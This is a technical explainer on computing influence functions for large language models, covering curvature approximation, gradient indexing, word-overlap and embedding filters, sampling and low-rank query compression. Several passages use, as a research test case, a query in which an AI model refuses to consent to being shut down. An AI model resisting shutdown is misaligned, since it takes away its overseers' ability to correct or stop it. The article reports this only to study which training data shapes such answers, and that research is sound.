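# Running influence functions on language models with billions of parameters: gradient compression, storage, search and cost

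## What an influence query computes and why it is expensive

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how much each training example pushed a model towards a given output. Frank Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Someone puzzled by a language model's answer can use them to rank the training documents by their estimated influence on that answer. Researchers use these rankings to debug models, find training data that teaches unwanted behaviour, and choose data for fine-tuning. The wider field is called training data attribution.

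For years, influence functions were run only on small models, and the largest as of 2022 had about 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ran them on a 52-billion-parameter model in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have since used four GPUs to run several attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model in *dattri-LLM*. Nearly all the progress came from new ways to compute a formula that barely changed.

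### The question and the formula

Suppose the training set had contained one more copy of some document. How would the finished model differ, and how much likelier would it be to produce the output in question? Retraining would settle the matter, at the price of one training run per document. An influence function replaces the retraining with calculus. Give the document a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, and work out how the best parameters move as $\epsilon$ leaves zero. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, they move at the rate

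$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the model's parameters, $\ell_i$ is the loss on document $i$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient, which has one entry per parameter. $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. In a training set of $N$ examples, adding a copy of an example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and deleting an example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

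Nobody wants to read a list of eight billion parameter changes, so the last step is to pick a single number $f$ that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a particular answer, and multiply its gradient by the parameter change. That gives the influence score in the form that large systems compute:

$$\text{score}(i) = \nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

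The query is the output whose causes someone is looking for, and $\nabla f$ is its gradient. The training gradient of example $i$ is $\nabla \ell_i$. The formula places the inverse of the curvature matrix $G + \lambda I$ between the two gradients. This matrix is used in place of $H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. If $f$ is a loss, a positive score means that deleting the example would raise the loss, so the example helped. Grosse and colleagues take $f$ to be the log-probability of an answer given its prompt and put a minus sign in front, which leaves the ranking unchanged. On their scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the answer's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. They rarely saw scores above 0.1, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a document above 1. The answers they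 examined seem to depend on a great many documents, each contributing a little.

$H$ needs a stand-in because language models do not meet the assumptions of the classical derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well. $H$ can then have zero or negative eigenvalues (curvatures along its principal directions) and no usable inverse. The stand-in uses $G$, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their current values and never has negative eigenvalues. Damping, which adds $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue, guarantees an inverse. With this substitution, the score instead approximates the effect of giving one example extra weight in training while a penalty keeps the model close to its current parameters and outputs.

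A toy model with two parameters shows what the inverse and the damping do. Let the curvature be 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, and let the query gradient and the training gradient both equal (1, 1). A plain dot product gives 2, half from each parameter. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.1 + 10. Almost all of the total now comes from the second, flatter direction, because the model can move far along it with little effect on its fit to the rest of the data. Grosse and colleagues set the damping term $\lambda$, which is added to the curvature, to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue in each layer. Here that would be about 0.5, and the sum becomes roughly 0.10 + 1.65. The flat direction still contributes more, but by a factor of about 17 instead of 100.

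### Three costs

Evaluating the formula over a whole corpus requires inverting the curvature matrix, computing a gradient for every training example, and storing or moving those gradients.

Inverting the matrix long seemed to be the hard part. With $n$ parameters, the matrix has $n^2$ entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $n^3$ operations (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*). At eight billion parameters, the matrix alone would fill about 128 exabytes. Koh and Liang avoided forming it by using an iterative solver, which approximates the product of the inverse and one chosen vector. But each iteration takes at least as much compute as a gradient, accurate results often need thousands of iterations, and the solver has to be run again for every new query.

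EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) removed most of that computation. It approximates $G$ by ignoring interactions between layers and describing each layer with two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. These matrices supply principal directions, and EK-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction separately. To apply the damped inverse, a program rotates a gradient into those directions, divides each entry by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates back. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of computation but happens once per model, and each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the iterative solver and, over several queries, orders of magnitude faster.

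A program can also save computation by multiplying the query gradient by the inverse first, then taking the dot product of the result, called the preconditioned query gradient, with each training gradient. For 100 queries and 10 million training sequences, it applies the inverse only 100 times. It must still compute 10 million training gradients and a billion dot products, which now account for most of the work.

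Computing a training gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, the same work as training on that example. Choe and colleagues estimate that doing this for the whole training set takes about as much compute as one epoch, meaning one full pass over the data, and note that for pretraining this often costs more than $1 million. Language models usually go through their pretraining data only once or a few times, so one epoch is a large part of the original training compute. Grosse and colleagues equate the compute required with that of pretraining, and a naive implementation repeats this work for every query. An influence score also needs each example's gradient separately, whereas an ordinary training step produces only the combined gradient of a batch.

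Storing the gradients for reuse would take a great deal of space, because each has as many entries as the model has parameters. In half precision, at two bytes per entry, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, and a million of them take 16 petabytes. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, report 2 to 62 GB per example for the OLMo 2 family of open models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Real corpora contain far more than a million examples. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text, whose full gradients would take nearly 6 exabytes.

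Even if storage were free, full gradients would be too slow to read. Grosse and colleagues observe that loading a gradient from disk takes longer than recomputing it, and a rough calculation supports this. A drive that delivers 10 GB per second needs 1.6 seconds to read a 16 GB gradient. Recomputing the gradient for a 512-token sequence requires a forward and backward pass, which takes about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. A data-centre GPU can do this in a fraction of a second.

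### Recomputing gradients or keeping an index

Full gradients require too much computation to recalculate for every query and take up too much space to store. Two basic designs have emerged in response.

In a recompute design, the program first computes the preconditioned query gradients and keeps them in memory during a pass over the training data. For each training example, it computes the gradient, takes its dot product with every query gradient, records the scores and discards the training gradient. The disk has to hold little beyond the curvature statistics and the scores, and the training gradients need no lossy compression. The drawback is that all the queries must be ready before the pass begins, and any later query requires another pass. Work on this design therefore focuses on narrowing down the training examples to examine, fitting as many queries as possible into one pass, and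 dividing the pass among many devices.

A gradient index trades precision for reuse. The program makes one pass over the data, shrinks each training gradient to a short vector and saves it. The usual way to shrink a gradient is to multiply it by a matrix $P$ with $n$ columns but only $k$ rows, where $k$ is far smaller than $n$. Choe and colleagues write the resulting score as

$$(P\nabla f)^{\top}\,(PHP^{\top})^{-1}\,(P\nabla \ell_i),$$

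with damping left out for brevity. The curvature matrix shrinks as well, from $n \times n$ to $k \times k$. In the system that Chang and colleagues built, $k$ is 65,536 for the whole model, or one number for every 120,000 or so parameters. A new query then takes one backward pass, the same projection, and a comparison with the stored vectors, which Choe and colleagues liken to an ordinary vector similarity search.

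Building an index still requires computing a gradient for every example, but this happens only once, and later queries reuse the stored vectors. Those vectors belong to one checkpoint (a saved state of the model's parameters), so a version of the model with further training needs its own index. Whoever builds the index also has to decide what to discard before knowing what people will ask, and Heo and colleagues start their method from this difficulty. The design depends on low-overhead projection during the backward pass, compact storage, a curvature matrix that fits in memory at the chosen $k$, and fast scanning of the stored vectors. Building the index over a large corpus takes many devices, just as recomputing the gradients does.

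Even on a small model, recomputing gradients takes much longer than searching a stored index but uses much less disk space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, recomputing gradients with EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries and used 2.1 GiB of disk. A projected index answered the same queries in 211 seconds, but it was less accurate and took up 575 GiB.

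The choice between a stored gradient index and streaming depends mostly on how many queries people will run and whether they know them beforehand. Bergson, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, supports both. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recommend a stored index when there are many queries, because the index is built once and serves all of them. Streaming suits a fixed set of queries over a training set whose gradients would be too large to store.

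### Measuring how good the scores are

Projection, compression and approximate curvature all change the scores, so engineers need a way to tell by how much. Three measures appear repeatedly in the literature.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), defined in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), measures how well influence scores predict the results of actual retraining. The method draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size. For each subset, the sum of its members' influence scores predicts how strongly a model trained on that subset would produce the queried output. A model is then trained on each subset and its output measured. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measurements, averaged over queries. Spearman correlation depends only on rank order. It is 1 when two orderings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses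 the other.

Suppose training examples A, B, C and D have influence scores of 5, 2, 1 and −3 for some answer, and we form four subsets of two examples each. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | −1.1 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | −1.6 | 3 |
| A, D | 2 | 3 | −1.4 | 2 |
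| C, D | −2 | 4 | −2.3 | 4 |

The scores rank the best and worst subsets correctly but swap the middle two. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares sum to 2, and Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6 \times 2 / (4 \times 15) = 0.8$. Doubling every influence score would leave the correlation at 0.8, because the order would stay the same.

Real evaluations use more subsets, and Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough. Scores in these evaluations are also much lower than 0.8. EK-FAC without gradient compression scored 0.26 in tests by Quirke and colleagues and 0.39 in tests by Li and colleagues, both with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Because scores for the same method differ this much between studies, LDS figures are best compared within a single study.

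Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is infeasible, so Chang and colleagues devised the tail-patch score as a substitute. They start from the final checkpoint, take one extra training step on a single retrieved example using the pretraining settings, and record how much the probability of the queried output changes. They average the change over the ten highest-ranked examples for each query, then over all queries. Li and colleagues report small averages, between roughly 0.1 and 1 per cent, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Unlike LDS, the tail-patch score covers only the top of the ranking and tests the effect of adding an example rather than leaving examples out.

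Measuring rank agreement requires no training. Heo and colleagues score the same candidate examples twice, once with compressed gradients and once with full gradients and EK-FAC, and compare the two rankings. They use Spearman correlation to compare the whole lists and NDCG@20 to compare the top. NDCG@20 measures how many of the 20 highest-ranked examples under full EK-FAC also appear in the compressed top 20, with more credit for higher places. A wrong example in first place lowers the score by about 0.14, and one in twentieth place lowers it by about 0.03. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, ranking the configurations by NDCG@20 correlated at 0.95 with ranking them by LDS, while ranking them by Spearman correlation correlated at 0.84. This is decent support for using rank agreement on models too large to retrain. But rank agreement only measures what compression loses relative to EK-FAC,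 so a compressed index that reproduced all of EK-FAC's mistakes would get a perfect score.

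## Searching only part of the training data: word-overlap filters and random samples

The simplest way to avoid computing a gradient for every training example is to leave most examples out. Researchers must choose which to leave out before knowing their influence scores, and mistakes are hard to notice because omitted documents never appear in the ranking. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues kept only documents that share rare words with the query, and in the rest they scanned a large random sample chosen without regard to the query.

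### Filtering by shared words

The filter comes from text search. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) is a family of formulas that rank documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. Grosse and colleagues modified a well-known member of the family called Okapi BM25. Their score for a query $Q$ and a training sequence $D$ is

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\frac{(k_1+1)\,e(t,D)}{k_1+e(t,D)}\;\text{IDF}(t).$$

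The sum runs over the query's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The term $e(t,D)$ is 1 if token $t$ occurs anywhere in the sequence and 0 otherwise, and $k_1$ is a constant set to 1.5. Ordinary BM25 uses the number of occurrences instead of $e$, and $k_1$ then controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score. Here the fraction equals $e(t,D)$ whatever the value of $k_1$, so the score is the sum of the IDF weights of the query tokens found in the sequence. Ordinary BM25 also corrects for document length, which is unnecessary here because every sequence has 512 tokens.

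The weight of a token depends on how many documents contain it:

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\left(\frac{C-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}+1\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n(t)$ is the number that contain $t$. A little algebra turns this into $\log\frac{C+1}{n(t)+0.5}$. A token found in nine documents out of ten has a weight of about 0.1, and one found in a single document out of a million has a weight above 13.

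Take the query "aspirin relieves headaches" and a corpus of a million documents, and treat each word as one token. If 1,000 documents contain "aspirin", 20,000 contain "relieves" and 5,000 contain "headaches", the weights are 6.9, 3.9 and 5.3. The document "Aspirin gave him headaches" contains two of the words and scores 12.2, although it means the opposite. The document "This painkiller eases a sore head" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares no words with the query and scores 0. If the filter keeps 10,000 documents, the paraphrase never gets an influence score, however much the model learned from it, because the 20,000 documents containing "relieves" all have higher overlap scores.

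Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest word-overlap scores for each query and computed training gradients and influence scores only for those. Scoring word overlap does not involve the model, so nearly all the computation goes into the 10,000 gradients, a thousandth of the number needed to scan 10 million sequences. But each query has its own candidates, so the saving shrinks as queries are added. A hundred queries may need a million gradients, and a thousand may need 10 million, as many as one unfiltered scan shared by all of them.

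### What shared words hide

The filtered searches produced some useful results, but Grosse and colleagues raised two objections to them. First, if two queries turn up different kinds of documents, the model may have learned the two answers in different ways, or the prompts may just contain different words. The influence scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because the filter selects the candidates without using the model. Second, the filter hides cases in which a model generalises between texts that are related in meaning but share few words, and the researchers considered these some of the most interesting patterns.

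This second problem probably gets worse as models grow. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction passage in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both share little wording with the query, so a word-overlap filter could easily drop them.

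A word-overlap filter can also miss relevant documents written in another language. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked unfiltered documents by their influence on factual answers and often found the answer in Spanish or Portuguese text. An English query shares little text with such a document beyond names and numbers.

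A word-overlap filter does not always exclude thematic matches. For the shutdown query, the top sequence from the filtered data was a piece about chronic illness, written as an argument between parts of the body. A long query contains many ordinary words, and a sequence can pass the filter on those alone, so whether a thematic match gets through is partly luck.

### How large a random sample has to be

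A random sample is not biased toward any vocabulary. Grosse and colleagues made it practical to scan one by compressing the query gradients enough to share each training gradient among many queries. To decide how many sequences to scan, they asked how large a random sample must be to contain ten sequences as influential as the filter's top ten.

To answer this, they scored about 5 million unfiltered sequences for each query and studied the top 500, or 0.01 per cent. Of the distributions they fitted to these scores, a power law matched best for most queries. Under a power law, the share of all sequences that score above some level $x$ is

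$$P(\text{score}>x)=p\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins, $p$ is the share of sequences in the tail (here 0.0001), and $a$ is an exponent fitted to the data. Finding ten sequences above $x$ takes a sample of about $10/P$.

To illustrate the estimate with invented numbers, suppose that the tail begins at a score of 0.01, $a$ is 2, and the filter's ten best sequences all score at least 0.1. Because 0.1 is ten times the score where the tail begins, the share of sequences above it is 0.0001/100, or one in a million, and the sample must contain 10 million sequences. If the ten best score only 0.07 or more, about 5 million will do. The required sample size is sensitive to this threshold, and Grosse and colleagues found that it varied a good deal between queries. They found that about 5 million sequences were enough for most queries, and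 they scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens, in the rest of their experiments.

A sample of this size can match the strength of what the filter finds, but that is a modest standard, because the filter misses some influential sequences and a larger sample would contain stronger ones. With an exponent of 2, a corpus 100 times the size of the sample should have a top score about ten times higher. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than any they show.

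### What a sample misses

Random sampling is most likely to miss rare facts. Suppose someone draws 5 million passages at random from a corpus of 365 million, the size of the one Chang and colleagues used. If ten passages in the corpus state a certain fact, the sample has about a 13 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With a hundred such passages, the chance is 75 per cent.

Ruis and colleagues saw signs of this when they scored 5 million documents, drawn from across pretraining, for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical reasoning questions for each model. At a given rank, influence scores varied more across factual questions than across reasoning questions. They concluded that factual answers depend on rarer and more specific documents, so luck plays a larger part in whether the sample includes them. For the smaller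 model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions. For the larger model, which had more obscure questions such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, the figure was 30 per cent.

Because Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample, their main result also has another possible explanation. They found that reasoning answers draw on many documents that demonstrate a general procedure, and that the most influential documents hardly ever contain the particular answer. They admit that the models might instead rely on documents so rare that the sample missed them all. Their evidence against this is fairly good. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents containing the answer to a reasoning step, but they ranked outside the top 500. Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type,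 which would be odd if each answer came from its own rare source.

Sampling remains common even for small models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions on GPT-2-type models, but scoring the full corpus still took too much compute, so the researchers drew 5 million sentences at random. For factual queries, they added every sentence they had already identified as relevant to the fact. This ensures that the sample contains the right answers, but it only works in experiments where researchers know them in advance.

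### Word overlap against influence on a whole corpus

Chang and colleagues' gradient index, TrackStar, covers all of C4, the public collection of web text on which they trained their model, without filtering or sampling. This let them compare influence with word overlap directly. They ran 5,415 factual queries through TrackStar, standard BM25, and Gecko, a general-purpose text embedding model that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors.

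They judged the results by tail-patch score and by mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the first passage that states the fact appears in the ranking. A query scores 1 if that passage is first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/4 if it is fourth, and the measure is the average score over all queries. A separate language model decided which passages stated the fact.

| Ranking method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
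|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar selects affect the model about two and a half times as much. A second test, on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, suggests that BM25's retrieval mistakes do not explain this gap. Even sentences that the dataset marks as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 per cent in that test, against 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar selected.

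Many influential passages help the model guess. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was a biography of an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The biography does not mention Shumye, but a model could use the first name to guess Ethiopia, and from that Addis Ababa, the correct answer. Other passages make a common answer such as "English" more likely in general.

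So BM25 is a poor replacement for influence scores when the aim is to find the passages that influenced the model. The comparison doesn't show whether BM25 would work well as a first stage, because each method ranked the whole corpus alone and the tail-patch score covers only its top ten passages. A first stage only has to get the influential passages somewhere into its top 10,000, which are then ranked again using gradients. An influential passage that BM25 ranks 3,000th would pass this filter, even though ranking it that low hurts BM25's score in the table.

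A word-overlap filter might find many of TrackStar's top passages, since 62 per cent of them contain at least part of the answer's name. But 10,000 passages are less than 0.003 per cent of C4, and far more than 10,000 of its passages must contain a word like "English".

### Measuring the loss

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap at greater depth in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They had six small language models complete 100 prompts, then ranked 100,000 web documents for each completion, once with BM25 and once with EK-FAC influence scores. For OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, BM25's top 1,000 documents included only 28 per cent of the 100 most influential ones. Its top 20,000, a fifth of the collection, included about 65 per cent. Random selections of the same sizes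 would have included 1 and 20 per cent, so word overlap does help, but a filter that keeps a fifth of the data still loses about a third of the most influential documents.

In a separate test, they mixed each query's 100 most influential documents with 100 random ones and checked how well BM25 could tell them apart. An influential document had a higher BM25 score than a random one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they instead used influence scores to tell BM25's top documents from random ones, the top documents scored higher 83 per cent of the time. The 63 per cent figure may slightly understate BM25's performance, because the test pooled scores from all the queries, and long queries tend to produce higher BM25 scores than short ones.

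How closely the two methods agreed depended heavily on the query. Their top documents matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include", which has distinctive words, but didn't overlap at all for "If you look closely, you will notice", which has none. A filter is therefore likely to work for queries with distinctive words and fail for queries without them.

These figures are hard to apply to a pretraining corpus. Grosse and colleagues' filter kept far less than 1 per cent of the data, so it presumably lost more of the influential documents. But Anders and colleagues ranked documents by the size of their influence regardless of sign, so their top 100 includes documents that made the completion less likely, which a search for helpful documents does not need. Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the influence scores. When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with plain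 gradient dot products, a cruder estimate, the overlap between the two top-100 lists fell from 11 per cent to 1 per cent.

Influence scores make errors that a word filter would prevent. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45 per cent of its top 50 were right. BM25 did well throughout, because the function's name appears in both the question and the relevant documents. Filtering first would therefore improve the final ranking here as well as reduce computation. This benefit depends on the query and the documents sharing a rare word, and ordinary questions often lack one.

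### Filtering by meaning

An embedding filter can keep a paraphrase that shares no words with the query. *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of filter before influence functions were applied to large language models, on a small classifier trained on 390,000 sentence pairs. It represented each example by its vector in the model's final layer, found the query's nearest neighbours, and computed influence only for those. Together with a faster approximation of the inverse curvature and four GPUs, this cut the time for one query from more than two hours to about a minute and a half.

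The filter dropped many of the most influential examples. The nearest 50,000 examples included close to 60 per cent of them, and the nearest 5,000 included about 20 per cent. Guo and colleagues also report correlations above 95 per cent between the fast scores and the full ones, but the fast method only scores examples that pass the filter, so these correlations are not evidence about the examples it dropped.

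Similar designs are still in use. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) ran a compute-intensive attribution method on only the 10,000 nearest neighbours of each generated image, assuming that these included the most influential training images.

General-purpose embeddings rank text by similarity of meaning, which is not the same as influence. In the C4 comparison, the examples Gecko chose affected the model even less than BM25's did. One remedy is to train the embedding on influence scores. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, computed gradient similarities for a modest set of examples and trained a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings. In a test with 66 factual queries and 5,473 candidate documents, the encoder's top 50 included 46 per cent of the documents that expressed the queried fact, compared with 35 per cent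 for BM25 and 28 per cent for the same encoder without the extra training. LESS, a gradient-based method, reached 50 per cent but took 43 minutes, whereas the encoder took 7 seconds after about 8 minutes of setup.

The gap was wider in a search for toxic training examples, where shared words are a weak guide. The encoder scored 0.65 and BM25 scored 0.29 on a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Kachler and colleagues warn that the encoder's quality drops significantly on kinds of data it did not see in training, and they leave indexing large collections to future work. The encoder would have to learn from gradients from every part of a very mixed corpus to serve as the first stage of a search through pretraining data.

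## Sharing one pass over the data between many queries

A system that recomputes training gradients can process all waiting queries in one pass over the training data, because each training gradient depends only on the model and the training example. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching. For 100 queries and 10 million sequences, it reduces the number of training gradients computed from a billion to 10 million.

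### The loop and its memory problem

The procedure fits in a few lines:

```
for each query q:
    v[q] = compress(precondition(gradient of q))

for each training example i:
    g = gradient of the loss on i
    for each query q:
        score[q, i] = dot(v[q], g)
    discard g
```

The first loop does all the preconditioning, so the program can drop the curvature statistics from memory before the second loop begins. Ruis and colleagues estimated that the EK-FAC statistics contain about 70 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 320 billion for one with 35 billion. Nearly all the computation happens in the second loop. This loop outputs a table with one score for each query-example pair, which takes only 4 GB for 100 queries and 10 million examples at four bytes per score.

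The list of query gradients, `v`, limits how many queries can share one pass. Without compression, 50 queries would take up 50 times as much memory as the model. Grosse and colleagues note that only a handful would fit. Moving them to disk would not help, because the program would have to read them all back for every new batch of training examples.

### Why query gradients compress well

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is a matrix of the same shape. For a query with $T$ tokens, that gradient is a sum with one term per token:

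$$\nabla_W f=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of numbers entering the layer at token $t$, and $s_t$ is the gradient at the layer's outputs for the same token. Every row of the matrix $s_t a_t^{\top}$ is a multiple of $a_t^{\top}$, so the matrix has rank 1. The gradient for a query of $T$ tokens is the sum of $T$ such matrices, so its rank is at most $T$. For a 20-token query, 20 pairs of vectors therefore describe the gradient exactly, even if the matrix has hundreds of millions of entries.

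Preconditioning can break this bound. EK-FAC divides each entry of the rotated gradient by its own damped curvature, and dividing entry by entry can raise the rank. Damping alone is enough to make this happen. Without damping, the simplest version of the factored curvature multiplies the gradient by one matrix on the left and another on the right, which cannot raise the rank.

Suppose that a rotated 2 × 2 gradient has a 1 in every entry, so its rank is 1, and that the curvatures are 1 and 2 in the first row and 2 and 4 in the second. Dividing by the curvatures gives

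$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1/2\\1/2&1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is half the first, so the rank is still 1. With damping of 1, the divisors become 2, 3, 3 and 5, and the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/3\\1/3&1/5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither row is now a multiple of the other, so the rank has risen to 2. In a real layer, the same effect can raise a gradient's rank from 20 to several thousand.

The added rank may contribute very little to the matrix, though. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with a size called its singular value. In the example, the two singular values are about 0.716 and 0.016, so dropping the second term changes no entry by more than 0.016. A truncated SVD keeps only the $r$ largest terms, and no other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to the original in total squared error.

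Real gradients may behave like this because only entries whose curvature is neither far below nor far above $\lambda$ should add much rank. Where the curvature is far below $\lambda$, every entry is divided by nearly the same number. Where it is far above $\lambda$, the curvatures are roughly products of a row factor and a column factor, as in the undamped example. Grosse and colleagues do not rely on this argument. They found that preconditioned gradients compress well in practice, and they kept 32 terms for each matrix.

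The table gives the memory needed in half precision, using the example of a layer with 32,768 inputs and 8,192 outputs in a model with 128 matrices of that size.

| | Full gradient | Rank-32 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per matrix | 268 million | 1.3 million |
| Memory per matrix | 537 MB | 2.6 MB |
| One query, all 128 matrices | 69 GB | 0.34 GB |
| 100 queries | 6.9 TB | 34 GB |

The factors are about 205 times smaller than a full query gradient. One full gradient would nearly fill a GPU with 80 GB of memory, while the factors for 100 queries would take up less than half of it. The weights alone of a model this size would take another 69 GB, so the work would still need more than one GPU.

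### Computing a score from the factors

The program never has to rebuild the full query gradient. Write the compressed version as $V\approx\sum_{k=1}^{32}u_k b_k^{\top}$, with the singular values absorbed into the vectors $u_k$. For a training gradient $G$, the layer's contribution to the score is

$$\langle V,G\rangle\approx\sum_{k=1}^{32}u_k^{\top}G\,b_k,$$

and adding up the contributions of all the layers gives the influence score.

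An example with one pair of vectors shows that this matches the ordinary dot product. Let $u=(1,2)$ and $b=(3,1)$, so $V$ has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and let $G$ have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of $V$ and $G$ and adding the products gives 3 + 0 + 12 + 2 = 17. The factors give the same result, since $Gb=(3,7)$ and its dot product with $u$ is 3 + 14 = 17.

A program can also skip forming $G$. The training gradient is itself a sum over tokens, so the same contribution equals

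$$\sum_{k=1}^{32}\sum_{t}(u_k\cdot s_t)(b_k\cdot a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ now come from the training sequence. In the small example, $G$ could come from two tokens, the first with $s=(1,2)$ and $a=(1,0)$ and the second with $s=(0,1)$ and $a=(0,1)$. Their terms are 5 × 3 = 15 and 2 × 1 = 2, which again add up to 17.

In this form, the score is a sum with one term for each token of the training sequence. Grosse and colleagues use such a breakdown to highlight the influential parts of a document. They warn against interpreting a token's term as the effect of deleting that token, because the inputs $a_t$ carry information from earlier tokens and the output gradients $s_t$ carry information from later ones.

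Compressing query gradients saves memory but adds arithmetic. For the layer above and a 512-token training sequence, a dot product with one full query gradient takes about half a billion operations. With a rank-32 query gradient, multiplying $G$ by the factors takes about 17 billion, and the token-by-token formula takes about 1.3 billion. A forward and backward pass through the same layer takes roughly 820 billion. Comparing gradients would therefore take as much work as computing them at around 50 queries when multiplying $G$ by the factors, and at several hundred with the token-by-token formula. Running times also depend on how quickly a GPU moves data, but the estimate is consistent with the results of Grosse and colleagues, who found that computing training gradients remained by far the main bottleneck in most of their experiments, even with query batching.

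### How much the compression changes the scores

Grosse and colleagues tested the compression on their 52-billion-parameter model. For the query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, scores from rank-32 gradients correlated highly with scores from full-rank gradients. They repeated the comparison for several queries and ranks, and describe the error at rank 32 as negligible. This is good evidence because it comes from the model they went on to study. The shutdown query was also a fair test because it has nearly 90 words, so its gradients can have a rank well above 32 even before preconditioning.

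Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check on a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They scored 4,656 training examples for each of 32 queries, added shortcuts one at a time, and measured the Pearson correlation between the resulting scores and scores computed without the shortcuts. Pearson correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, form a rising straight line.

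| Shortcuts | Average correlation with the original scores |
|---|---|
| Truncated SVD | 0.96 |
| Approximate SVD | 0.96 |
| Approximate SVD, curvature factors in 2 blocks | 0.95 |
| Approximate SVD, curvature factors in 4 blocks | 0.93 |

The approximate SVD speeds up the processing of queries. With 100 queries and 128 matrices per query, the program must decompose 12,800 large matrices. The approximate algorithm multiplies each matrix by a small set of random vectors, which picks out the directions in which the matrix is largest, and then runs an exact SVD on the much smaller matrix that results. Ruis and colleagues found it significantly faster than the exact version, and it was no less accurate in this test. The last two rows add a separate shortcut in the curvature estimate, which keeps only blocks along the diagonal of each curvature factor and sets everything else to zero.

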